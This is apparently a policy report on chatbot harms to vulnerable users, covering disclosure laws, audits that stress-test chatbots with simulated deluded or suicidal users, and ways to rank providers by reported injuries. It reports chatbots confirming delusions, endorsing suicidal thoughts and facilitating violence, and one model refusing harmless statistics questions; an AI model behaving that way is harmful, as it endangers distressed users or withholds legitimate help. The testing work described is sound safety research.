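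Settlements can also require companies to publish information. When American states settled with the tobacco industry in 1998, the companies had to put millions of pages of internal documents online. The states suing OpenAI could ask for similar disclosures, such as regular figures on reported injuries. However, lawyers choose documents to win a case, so readers also need to know how many users the company had and how it responded to judge a damaging memo.

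The table shows who can expect to see what.

| Source | Officials or parties to the case | The public |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Yearly referral count and protocols, from July 2027 | Posted data from the same reports, and protocol details on companies' websites |
| Adam's Law (minors only) | Audit summaries, and full reports for cause | Child safety policies and short audit summaries |
| New York's companion law | No regular reports | No regular reports |
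| EU AI Act (most powerful models) | Serious incidents the developer accepts | No regular reports |
| FTC orders of 2025 | Detailed answers from seven companies | No findings found by December 2026 |
| Lawsuits | Records exchanged in discovery | Unsealed filings and trial evidence |

### Objections and replies

Industry's main complaint about SB 243 was that it covered too much. A coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that people are less likely to mistake general-purpose chatbots for humans than companion characters. The Assembly committee replied that the danger is emotional attachment, which people also form to ChatGPT. The evidence supports the committee, since most of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed involved ChatGPT. The dispute continues, and a cable and broadband association wants California to adopt New York's narrower definition, according to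 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking wording in state laws that would exempt some of their key products.

The coalition also said that reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose chatbots without making users much safer. The committee answered that the large companies already detect suicidal users and refer them to help, so they presumably count the referrals too. That answer is persuasive for reports that count referral banners, but audits cost more. The committee argued for audits on the grounds that companies should not be "grading their own homework".

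Ambrose, writing for a technology policy think tank, warns that differing state laws would complicate compliance and still fail to protect children. They would also make the data harder to compare, because each state could define "referral" or "companion chatbot" differently. A shared reporting form would help both companies and researchers if it required more information than California does.

TechNet's coalition also objected to private lawsuits, arguing that they punish trivial glitches and "heavily incentivize non-public settlements", and that only the Attorney General should enforce the law. The committee's analysis does not answer that point. Secret settlements make harm harder to count, but without private suits families would lose their main way of obtaining records. Legislators kept private suits in both laws. Adam's Law allows them only if a child has suffered actual harm, and emotional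 harm must amount to serious distress.

Privacy advocates worry more about the data that companies must collect to comply. Checking everyone's age can require adults to show an identity document or have their faces scanned before discussing something private. Adam's Law lets a company avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children. Otherwise, the company can rely on an age bracket supplied by the user's phone. California's proposed rules for web users would allow methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

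SB 243 bars personal information from the yearly reports. The conversations that Adam's Law preserves pose a greater privacy risk. They may be the only evidence of what a chatbot wrote to a child who died, but some will belong to children who survived and had written about abuse at home. When a child is in imminent danger, Adam's Law excuses the company from alerting a parent if the alert could itself put the child at risk of serious harm, but it makes no such exception to the separate duty to tell a parent after serious self-harm.

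## Testing the chatbots side by side

Regulators and courts keep much of what they obtain confidential, but anyone can send a chatbot a message and read the reply. Outside testers send the same messages to several models and grade the replies. Like the scores that providers publish, their results count bad replies rather than injuries to users. Unlike providers, however, the testers give every model the same test, and no provider picks the questions.

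### How testers build a test

Most tests start with invented users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used 30. Three psychiatrists wrote the profiles by pairing five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a belief or approve a risky plan. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) also used 30. A language model created them by recombining details from 40 reports of real cases in which a chatbot had reinforced a delusion.

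A second language model usually plays the user, and it can behave in ways no person would. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently while still typing to ChatGPT. ChatGPT responded positively. Such lapses may be uncommon. When Weilnhammer and colleagues showed clinicians samples of their simulated conversations, they rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial.

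Scenarios can also be too easy. A scenario in which the user states a plan outright tests only whether the chatbot recognises an emergency. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early test with scripted conversations, every model did badly when the user asked for help with a commune or retreat that was really a cult. Developers can also train on published scenarios, deliberately or not, which can inflate later scores.

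Next, testers choose between the product and the developer interface (API), which lets software send messages straight to a model. The API is cheap and easy to automate, but it leaves out most of what a provider adds around the model.

Kirgis and colleagues compared how GPT-4o and GPT-5 behave in ChatGPT and through the API. They ran 14 scenarios on each model in both settings, which made 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. Research assistants pasted every message into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred the user to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and ChatGPT did worse than the API. Because the direction of the gap differed between the two models, no single correction can turn an API score into a product score.

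A model's behaviour through the API can also change while its name stays the same, so a test result needs a date as well as a model name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with those of a similar test from August, made through an API model of the same name. Bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one in August, but good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar margin in October.

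The third decision is how often to run each scenario. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. If a chatbot fails a scenario with probability p, the chance that n runs will show at least one failure is:

chance of seeing a failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure happens 5% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once is 5% in one run, 14% in three and more than 99% in 100. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each combination of user and model three times. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) collected one reply per message in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, then repeated two of their 200 combinations five more times. Claude took the same position every time, while Grok endorsed suicidal thoughts in four of the five repeats and hedged in the fifth. Single runs are enough to estimate an average over many scenarios, but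 they are likely to miss a rare, disastrous reply.

### Who grades the replies

Human graders are slow and often disagree. Nicholls and colleagues used three coders with psychology training, who did not know which model had written each reply. The coders practised on 32 sample replies and refined their definitions before starting. On the 40 replies that all three coded, their intraclass correlation was 0.86, where 1 means identical scores. But a single coder graded 135 of the 195 replies, so most scores depend on one person's judgement.

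Agreement can be much lower without that joint training. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning individual replies were, the intraclass correlation was only 0.31. Training makes graders more consistent, but they may just be learning to overlook the same problems.

A language model can grade thousands of replies cheaply. A complete run of DelusionEval, the test that replays harmed users' real conversations, cost between $34 and $228 per model, including grading, so a regulator or a newspaper could afford one.

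The model's grades still need to be checked against people's. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between their automated grader and individual clinicians, compared with 0.41 between one clinician and another. They conclude that the software was at least as reliable as a second clinician. That is fair, but the clinicians' agreement with each other was low, and a correlation of 0.49 means that the automated grades account for about a quarter of the variation in a clinician's ratings.

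Agreement also depends on what the graders are looking for. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, people and software agreed well on whether a reply confirmed a delusion and whether it sent the user to get help. They agreed much less about empathy, and the human graders also disagreed with one another about it. Scores for referring users to help are therefore more trustworthy than scores for empathy.

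### Tests of a single message

In the simplest test, researchers send one message and grade one reply. In a 2025 study for RAND, an American research institute, McBain and colleagues asked 13 clinicians to sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels by the risk that a direct answer would help someone hurt themselves. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, which produced 9,000 replies, and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or deflected.

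The chatbots broadly matched the clinicians on the questions with the highest and lowest risk. None of them directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. They did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. Claude gave direct answers most often and Gemini by far the least, even declining some harmless questions about statistics. Gemini therefore ranks first if the aim is to avoid dangerous answers, but last if it is to inform people who ask for good reasons. All three companies have since replaced the models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

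In a 2026 *JAMA Psychiatry* study, Shen and colleagues tested how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis rather than suicide. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychotic symptoms might make and matched each with an ordinary statement of similar length and form. They entered both sets into three versions of ChatGPT, and clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them. All three versions replied less appropriately to the psychotic statements, and the free version did worst. The study's main strength is the matched statements, which show that the psychotic content, rather than a general weakness in the replies, caused the problem. But the study covers only one company, so its results can't be used to rank providers.

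A single-message test would also miss a case like that of Ruth, the fictional accountant who became manic after weeks of flattery. Her first message asked for help with a pricing formula, and almost any reply would have passed.

### Tests that supply the earlier conversation

Testers can see how a model behaves late in a conversation by giving it a ready-made history and grading what it writes next. Nicholls and colleagues created one such history by having a researcher play "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in conversation with an earlier version of ChatGPT. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that the world was a simulation, and the chatbot took a name, claimed to be conscious and helped collect evidence.

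The team then sent test messages to five models through the API. They tested twelve messages with no conversation history, again with the first 50 turns, and again with all 116, and four more only with the full history. Subjects included stopping medication, hiding beliefs from a psychiatrist and cutting off family. Coders scored the replies from 0 to 3 on risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and on protective ones, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

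The models fell into two groups by average risk score. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.26, while GPT-4o scored 1.51, Gemini 3 Pro 1.60 and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.91. Differences within each group were too small to distinguish from chance.

The written replies show some differences that the averages hide. Gemini often tried to prevent harm while accepting the delusion. For example, it urged Lee to keep taking his medication, but told him this would help him catalogue faults in the simulation. Such advice protects a user only while he believes what the chatbot says about his imaginary world. Claude usually stopped supporting the delusion, admitted that it had helped to build it and directed Lee to other people, but in a few replies it too argued as if the delusion were true. GPT-5.2 performed worst when it had no conversation history, and sometimes treated delusional statements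 as metaphors.

These results all come from one story about one fictional man. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing only five models, for using a script that adapted during the conversation, and for not treating the AI itself as an object of delusion. The last objection is hard to accept, since Lee's chatbot claims to be conscious and he declares his love for it in one of the test messages.

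DelusionEval uses real conversations instead of a fictional one. Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the 18 harmed users' transcripts. For each user message, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. The next message still came from the original transcript, so the model's reply never changed the course of the conversation.

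The team tested 16 models from five companies, running two of the models at two levels of reasoning. GPT-5.1 graded the replies for 16 behaviours. In earlier checks, its agreement with human graders beyond chance (kappa) was 0.51. For four of the behaviours, the table gives the share of replies that showed each one.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Attributed grand significance | Discouraged self-harm | Facilitated violence |
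|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 70.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% | 47.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% | 37.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.1% | 30.0% | 9.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 49.1% | 37.4% | 14.9% |

The second column is the closest these tests come to Ruth's case. In one excerpt, a user asked for an optimistic valuation of several inventions, including one that had supposedly broken a standard form of encryption. A Claude model replied with a plan to license that invention to governments and defence contractors.

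The self-harm column counts every reply in an excerpt, including replies to messages that do not mention suicide, so a model that urges the user to get help once and then moves on will score lower than one that repeats the advice each time. The excerpts for that column came from only six people, and those for violence from four, so one person's unusual conversations could shift either figure considerably.

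Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and the small GPT-5.4 Mini endorsed them less often than the full GPT-5.4. Among Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so nearly twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A provider that moves users to a cheaper model at busy times may therefore change their risk in a way that a score for its top model will not show.

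DelusionEval also shows that a replay can produce far fewer harmful replies than the original conversations. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and in the excerpts chosen because the chatbot had endorsed a delusion, 85.4% of the replies did so. When the team ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, the share was 36.7%. Part of the drop comes from selection, because the researchers chose excerpts with bad replies, and a new reply from the same model would usually be better. Moore and colleagues add that the users' chatbots may have had system prompts, memories or model versions that the replay lacked. If so, the test understates the danger of the real product.

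### Tests with a simulated user

When testers give a model the history of a conversation that has already gone wrong, they can see how it continues, but not whether it would have let the conversation go wrong. To test that, they need to have the model talk with someone who reacts to its replies.

Aquilina and colleagues ran 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six models. Each fictional person had two versions who were equally distressed, but only one was deluded. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the delusion, which most other tests cannot do. The last four turns of each conversation involved self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm others.

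When the users were distressed but not deluded, all six models confirmed false beliefs in fewer than 6% of turns. When the users were deluded, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed below 5%, but Llama 3.3 70B rose to 41%, and three smaller open models rose to between 53% and 61%. The models detected distress about equally often whether or not the user was deluded, but they directed deluded users to help up to 4.5 times less often.

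The team also tested extra instructions. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce how often it confirmed delusions. Telling it to check for delusional beliefs, with guidance on how to respond, helped, but the model still directed deluded users to help less often than other users. This counts against safeguards that look only for distress, since the weaker models had already detected the distress.

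Weilnhammer and colleagues made the test harder by instructing their simulated users to draw out unsafe replies while staying in character, but without directly asking for instructions for self-harm or violence. They ran each of 30 simulated users with nine models, three times per model, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A grader scored each conversation from 1 (nothing concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

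Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02). Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. Scores were worst for users with psychosis or mania and best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Conversations with healthy users who had the same six aims scored significantly lower.

The University of Oxford, which helped lead the work, warns that the audit is a stress test and does not show how often such exchanges occur in ordinary use. The same caution applies to the other multi-turn tests.

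Published results also go out of date quickly. *Nature Medicine* published the audit on 7 August 2026, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health). By then, OpenAI had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, and Anthropic from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.

### What happens as conversations get longer

Nicholls and colleagues found that a longer conversation history made some models less safe and others safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all 116 turns, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok's was already 1.65 with no history. GPT-5.2's safety score, which averages the protective behaviours, rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns, and Claude's rose from 1.96 to 2.79. A test without any history would have made GPT-4o look much safer than it was in a long conversation,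 and GPT-5.2 look less safe.

DelusionEval seems to contradict this, because adding hundreds of earlier messages made GPT-5.4 less protective. After adjusting for how often the original chatbot had already behaved the same way, Moore and colleagues estimated that each additional 100 messages raised the share of delusional replies by about four percentage points and lowered the share of replies discouraging harm by about four. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or facilitating harm. They measured the effect of length only for GPT-5.4, so it may differ for the other models.

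The two results are compatible if earlier messages have two effects. One odd message is weak evidence of a delusion, and some history gives the model the evidence it needs to recognise one. Beyond that point, more history may mainly lead the model to adopt the conversation's tone and assumptions. Nicholls and colleagues compared no history with some, while Moore and colleagues added much more history to excerpts that already had some. Claude's safety score fits this explanation, falling from 2.79 after 50 turns to 2.47 after 116. But that drop was modest, and nobody has yet tested one model across the whole range from no history to a long one.

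In the Weilnhammer audit, replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Some of that rise comes from the audit's design. The simulated user ended the conversation once it judged that the chatbot had clearly failed, so the worst replies tend to come last.

Another experiment gives better evidence that early replies affect later ones. The team found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, replies scored about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale than in an unaltered copy of the conversation. The effect was small but did not clearly fade. A provider that catches the first bad reply may prevent some later ones.

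### Tests through the product

All four of these multi-turn tests used the models outside the companies' products. Common Sense Media's reviews fill part of that gap. For its November 2025 review of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, it worked with a Stanford psychiatry lab and used the chatbots much as a teenager would. The chatbots' replies got worse in longer conversations, and the nonprofit advised teenagers not to use any of the four for mental health support.

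Reviews like this are more realistic but somewhat less controlled. Testers who improvise cannot have exactly the same conversation with every chatbot, and an overall rating such as "unacceptable" combines the quality of replies with age checks, privacy and other policies. But testers using this approach found that ChatGPT's alerts to parents were failing to arrive, which they could not have discovered by testing the model alone.

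None of the multi-turn tests includes companion chatbots such as Character.AI or Replika. Those that cover Meta test its Llama models, not its Meta AI chatbot.

### Where the rankings disagree

Lower scores are better in every row of the table except the first. The fifth row reverses DelusionEval's figures for discouraging self-harm so that lower is better there too.

| Test and measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Meta |
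|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: questions about suicide answered directly (lower is not always better) | ChatGPT: middle | Claude: most | Gemini: fewest | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nicholls and colleagues: risk, 0 to 3 | GPT-5.2 Instant: 0.12; GPT-4o: 1.51 | Opus 4.5: 0.26 | Gemini 3 Pro: 1.60 | Grok 4.1 Fast: 1.91 | Not tested |
| Aquilina and colleagues: turns that confirmed a delusion | GPT-5.5: under 5% | Haiku 4.5: under 5% | Not tested | Not tested | Llama 3.3 70B: 41% |
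| DelusionEval: replies that endorsed a delusion | GPT-5.4: 1.2% | Opus 4.7: 12.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 32.1% | Grok 4.20: 62.3% | Not tested |
| DelusionEval: replies that did not discourage self-harm | GPT-5.4: 30.0% | Opus 4.7: 52.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 62.6% | Grok 4.20: 62.6% | Not tested |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues: concern, 1 to 10 | GPT-5: 3.02 | Sonnet 4.5: 1.02 | Above 3.02 | Grok 4: highest | Llama 3.1 70B: above 3.02 |

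Across the multi-turn tests, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic did better than the Google, xAI and Meta models tested alongside them, and Grok had the worst score for delusions or general concern in every test that included it. Self-harm was a partial exception, since Grok 4.20 discouraged it as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro and more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did so in 28.3% of replies.

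Test results differ on whether OpenAI or Anthropic performs better. Nicholls et al. and Aquilina et al. found that the two performed equally well. OpenAI performed much better in DelusionEval, and Anthropic did in the Weilnhammer audit.

Differences in model versions could explain this, since the newest OpenAI model was different in each of the four tests. Moore and colleagues advise against comparing progress across companies because the companies released their models at different times. Another explanation is that the tests treat warmth differently. DelusionEval counts expressions of friendship among the behaviours linked to delusion, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed friendship in 40.8% of the relevant replies, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4. Nicholls and colleagues also found Claude the warmest model but left warmth out of their risk score because it did not consistently rise or fall with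 the risky or protective behaviours. However, warmth cannot explain the gap in endorsing delusions.

The choice of grader may also affect the results. DelusionEval used an OpenAI model as its grader, and OpenAI came first. The Weilnhammer audit used Anthropic's models both to play the user and to grade, and Anthropic came first. Of the two tests that found the companies roughly equal, one used human coders who did not know which model they were grading, and the other, by Aquilina and colleagues, used a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That grader did not obviously favour related models, since a closely related Qwen model was among the worst performers.

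Weilnhammer and colleagues checked for favouritism by retesting Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both the simulated user and the grader. Claude's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. They argue that this rules out favouritism because 1.9 is still below GPT-5's 3.02. But GPT-5's score came from the Anthropic user and grader, and the team did not report retesting it with GPT-5 in those roles. A fair check would grade every model's replies with both companies' models. Until someone does that, the order of the top two is uncertain. The gap between them and Grok is so large and consistent that the choice of grader is unlikely to explain it.

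### Who pays the testers

Several testers have ties to the companies that make or sell chatbots. OpenAI supported DelusionEval through a grant programme on mental health and AI, and Google supported it through an academic programme. OpenAI's newest models did best on the test and Google's did not, so funding alone does not explain the ranking.

Microsoft, which sells the Copilot chatbot, paid for the clinicians' ratings in the Weilnhammer audit. The senior author works for Microsoft and owns shares in the company, and the lead author is a paid consultant to its AI division. Most of the remaining funding came from a British government grant. The audit compared nine models from Microsoft's competitors and did not include Copilot.

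Common Sense Media announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, and in January 2026 the two backed a joint California ballot proposal on children's AI safety. Common Sense Media later published highly critical tests of ChatGPT's version for teenagers, which suggests that the relationship did not stop it from criticizing OpenAI. Mental health companies also have an interest in the results. Spring Health, which sells mental health care, developed VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, according to TechTarget's *New framework aims to drive ethical AI use in mental health*. Such a company could benefit if general-purpose chatbots look unsafe or if its own test becomes the standard.

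A financial tie is a reason to check a result rather than discard it, and checking is easier when testers release the conversations. Nicholls and colleagues put every reply online, and Weilnhammer and colleagues built a public website for reading theirs. Anyone who suspects the grader was biased can regrade those replies. Moore and colleagues can share only anonymised excerpts, under an agreement, because their conversations come from real people.

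### Whether scores predict harm

No published study appears to show that users of a chatbot with better scores suffer fewer injuries. Nicholls and colleagues say they could not measure the effect on real users, and Moore and colleagues warn that a good score on DelusionEval does not make a model clinically safe.

GPT-4o scored badly on several of the tests and features in many of the reported cases, but this is weak evidence that the tests work. The cases came first, and researchers designed the tests with them in mind. DelusionEval draws most of its excerpts from GPT-4o conversations. GPT-4o's wide use alone would also put it in many cases.

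Grok did worst in both of the tests that measured it on delusions, yet Nicholls and colleagues note that it is largely absent from reports of AI-associated delusions. Perhaps fewer vulnerable people use it, its users' cases go unreported, or its exaggerated replies are less convincing to users than they look to a grader. Only the last explanation would cast doubt on the tests, and nobody has the data to choose between the three.

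Researchers could check the link between test scores and harm by comparing people who needed hospital treatment after heavy chatbot use with people who used the same chatbot as much and showed similar warning signs but came to no harm. Graders would score the chatbot's replies without knowing which group each conversation came from. If the replies to the harmed group were no worse, the tests would be measuring something other than danger. DelusionEval has conversations only from people who were harmed, so researchers cannot use it alone for this comparison. A provider could make the comparison if patients agreed to link their medical records to their chatbot accounts.

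## Ranking providers fairly

Nobody has shown that chatbots with better test scores injure fewer users, so a ranking of providers by harm has to start from reports of harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of reports mixes three things:

reports = users × harm per user × share of harms reported

People who compare providers usually want to know how dangerous each chatbot is, but a chatbot with ten times as many reports as another may simply be more popular or better known to journalists.

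### The procedure

1. Write the question down. Mengesha and colleagues use a template that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period.
2. Name the product and the models that ran behind it. "OpenAI" is too broad and "GPT-5" leaves out the rest of the chatbot.
3. Match the reports and the user numbers by month, country and age group.
4. Choose the measure, and rank injuries, warning signs and bad replies separately.
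5. Divide by use.
6. Ask why people might report one chatbot more readily than another, and work out how strong that effect would have to be to change the order.
7. State the uncertainty, and call two providers tied if the data cannot separate them.

For the last step, Mengesha and colleagues rank the possible evidence from best to worst: a direct measurement from an authoritative source, an estimate pieced together from partial sources, and a range from experts. The researchers recommend giving no estimate if the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100. A rate is only as reliable as the less reliable of the two figures behind it, harm and use.

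### Reports per user

The Human Line Project collected 185 accounts, which Morrin and colleagues analysed. These accounts are a good example because most of them name a chatbot. Comparing the chatbots requires knowing how many reports each one drew, relative to its number of users, while the form was open from August 2025 to February 2026.

The best user numbers come from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), which uses a survey of American adults taken two weeks after the last report. Pew asked about every chatbot in the same survey, which avoids mixing companies' different definitions of a user. The survey population doesn't fully match the people who filed reports, since 69% of the reports came from North America and the rest came from elsewhere or from people who gave no location.

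| Chatbot | Reports (95% interval) | US adults who ever use it | Reports per 1% of adults (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 126 (105–150) | 44% | 2.9 (2.4–3.4) |
| Character.AI | 15 (8–25) | 3% | 5.0 (2.8–8.2) |
| Gemini | 8 (3–16) | 24% | 0.3 (0.1–0.7) |
| Claude | 7 (3–14) | 6% | 1.2 (0.5–2.4) |
| Grok | 5 (2–12) | 8% | 0.6 (0.2–1.5) |

Dividing by users moves Character.AI from a distant second to first, and Gemini from third to last.

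The intervals show how much chance alone could affect the figures. If reports arrive independently, a long-run average of 2.8 would produce seven or more reports only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 14.4 would produce seven or fewer just as rarely. A count of 7 is therefore compatible with any average from about 3 to 14. The order of Gemini, Claude and Grok by raw count is therefore not meaningful, and the intervals for their rates per user also overlap. The intervals don't include errors in the survey, which matter most for the smallest chatbots. Pew's rounded 3% for Character.AI could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, so rounding alone could put its rate anywhere from 4.3 to 6.0.

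Age is a bigger problem for Character.AI. Pew surveyed only adults, but 13 of the 185 reports concern someone under 18. Morrin and colleagues list ages and chatbots separately, so up to 13 of the 15 Character.AI reports could be about minors. If all 13 were, only two adult reports would remain, and Character.AI's rate would fall from 5.0 to 0.7, well below ChatGPT's. Character.AI may therefore not belong first in the table.

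The choice of month matters almost as much, because most of the dated harms began between April and September 2025, before the survey. *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026) gives shares of daily American app users from the analytics firm Apptopia. In January 2025, ChatGPT had 69.1%, Gemini 14.7% and Grok 1.6%. A year later, their shares were 45.3%, 25.1% and 15.2%. With the later shares, Grok and Gemini have almost the same rate, far below ChatGPT's. With the earlier ones, Grok's rate is above ChatGPT's. The right figure lies somewhere between, but Grok's five reports are too few to settle the order.

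Companies' own user totals are a poor substitute for Pew's figures. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) cites 750 million monthly users for Gemini and an estimated 810 million for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT estimate looks too low, because OpenAI had already claimed 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and a monthly total should be clearly larger than a weekly one. Using these totals, ChatGPT's rate is about 15 times Gemini's, compared with about nine times using Pew's figures.

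Pew's percentages are also flawed because they count someone who tried Gemini once as much as someone who talks to ChatGPT every night. The shares for the seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116%, but Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) shows that only 49% of adults use chatbots. So the average user must have tried more than two of them, and only about half of users open one every day.

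### Reports per hour

Time spent should capture exposure better than a yes-or-no question. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, a summary of data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, gives monthly averages of about 215 minutes per user for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying each chatbot's share of adults by its hours per user, and dividing the reports by the result, gives:

- ChatGPT: 126 / (44 × 3.58) = 0.80
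- Claude: 7 / (6 × 2.00) = 0.58
- Gemini: 8 / (24 × 1.67) = 0.20

ChatGPT's rate is about 2.5 times Claude's per user but only 1.4 times Claude's per hour, and the interval for Claude's hourly rate (0.23 to 1.20) now includes ChatGPT's. The figures for minutes of use are from 2026, after most of the harms began. Huang notes that Claude's average had risen by 40 minutes. At the earlier average of 80 minutes, Claude's rate would be 0.88, slightly above ChatGPT's, unless ChatGPT's average was then below about 196 minutes.

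Time spent on a chatbot can change quickly. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports that use by the heaviest tenth of Claude's users rose from 39 minutes a day in June 2025 to 186 in December, while the figure for ChatGPT fell from 148 to 139. Blacker attributes Claude's rise to features such as better coding. Coding carries less risk than personal conversation, so a chatbot can lower its rate of harm per hour by attracting programmers. Dividing by hours of personal conversation would be fairer, but only the providers could supply that figure.

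Different sources can also average time over different groups of users. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) ranks Claude first for time spent in January, at 34.7 minutes, while Sensor Tower puts ChatGPT well ahead. Both can be right, because Apptopia averages over people who open the app on a given day and Sensor Tower averages over everyone who uses it in a month. Multiplying Apptopia's minutes by Pew's share of adults would count time for people who had not opened the app that day.

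The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* quotes the chief executive's figure of 80 minutes of use a day. This figure is not comparable with the monthly averages, but it allows a rough check. Character.AI has the highest rate per user, but its rate per hour would be lower than ChatGPT's if its users averaged a little over 12 minutes a day. Even if only one in five used it on a given day, for 80 minutes each, the average across all users would be 16 minutes, which is above that threshold.

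| Reports divided by | Order, highest rate first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | ChatGPT, Character.AI, Gemini, Claude, Grok |
| US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini |
| Share of daily US app users, January 2025 | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Share of daily US app users, January 2026 | ChatGPT, then Grok and Gemini level |
| Adult users × monthly hours | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini |

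The rate of harm per hour can mislead when a chatbot harms people partly by keeping them talking all night. The extra hours are part of the harm, but dividing by them makes the chatbot look safer. The rate per user is therefore more useful to someone deciding which chatbot to let a relative use, while the rate per hour is more useful for comparing how bad the chatbots' replies are.

### Who gets reported

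The form for relatives and friends had tick boxes for ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI. Anyone reporting Gemini, Claude or Grok had to choose "Other" and type the name. A relative unsure which chatbot was involved might well have ticked the most familiar name.

The results give mixed support for that suspicion. ChatGPT, which had a box, appears in 79% of second-hand accounts and 58% of first-hand ones. Character.AI also had a box, but it appears in two second-hand accounts and 13 first-hand ones. Gemini, Claude, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot, which had no boxes, together have 11 mentions in each group. This comparison tests the effect of the boxes only if the form for users offered different options, and the two groups also differ in other ways, such as age.

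To match ChatGPT's rate per user, Claude would need 17 reports instead of 7, and Gemini would need 69 instead of 8. The form produced only 90 usable accounts in total, so missing boxes cannot plausibly explain a shortfall of some 60 Gemini reports. A shortfall of ten Claude reports would also be large for one form, but it is less implausible.

Publicity could have a larger effect than the boxes, because it influences who looks for a support group. Many news stories in 2025 were about ChatGPT, so its users may have been quicker to recognise their own experience in them. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. People also choose chatbots for different reasons, and a lonely person may be more likely to pick one that offers companionship, so even a perfectly counted rate of harm would reflect who uses a chatbot as well as how it behaves.

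The reports therefore support only one fairly firm comparison, that ChatGPT drew more reports per user than Gemini. They are not enough to rank Gemini, Claude and Grok against each other or to place Character.AI. They also describe the products of 2025, and every provider has changed its models since.

### What raw counts are good for

Raw counts are the right measure for deciding where to act first. Preventing a tenth of the ChatGPT cases would have avoided about 13 of these reports, slightly more than preventing all the Claude and Grok cases combined. A regulator with a small staff should probably start with ChatGPT, even if another chatbot has a higher rate per user. The same reasoning applies to a hospital deciding which chatbot to ask patients about by name.

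Counts also need no assumptions about users or hours. Those assumptions can change the ranking completely, as the table of orders shows. But counts hide small products that are unusually dangerous. Pew found that 7% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had used Character.AI, compared with 1% of those over 50. A chatbot can therefore matter a great deal to one age group even if it adds little to a national total.

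### The penalty for disclosure

Two invented providers, Alder and Birch, each have 50 million users, and each one's chatbot contributes to 100 serious injuries a year. Alder looks for these injuries by inviting reports from families and following up on flagged conversations. It finds 60 and publishes the number. Birch does not look for them. Journalists find five cases at each company, and Alder's five are among the 60 it found.

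A ranking by public cases makes Alder look 12 times as dangerous as Birch. Alder's records also help people who sue it, because they show that the company knew about the danger. Birch never made such records, so someone suing it may find none.

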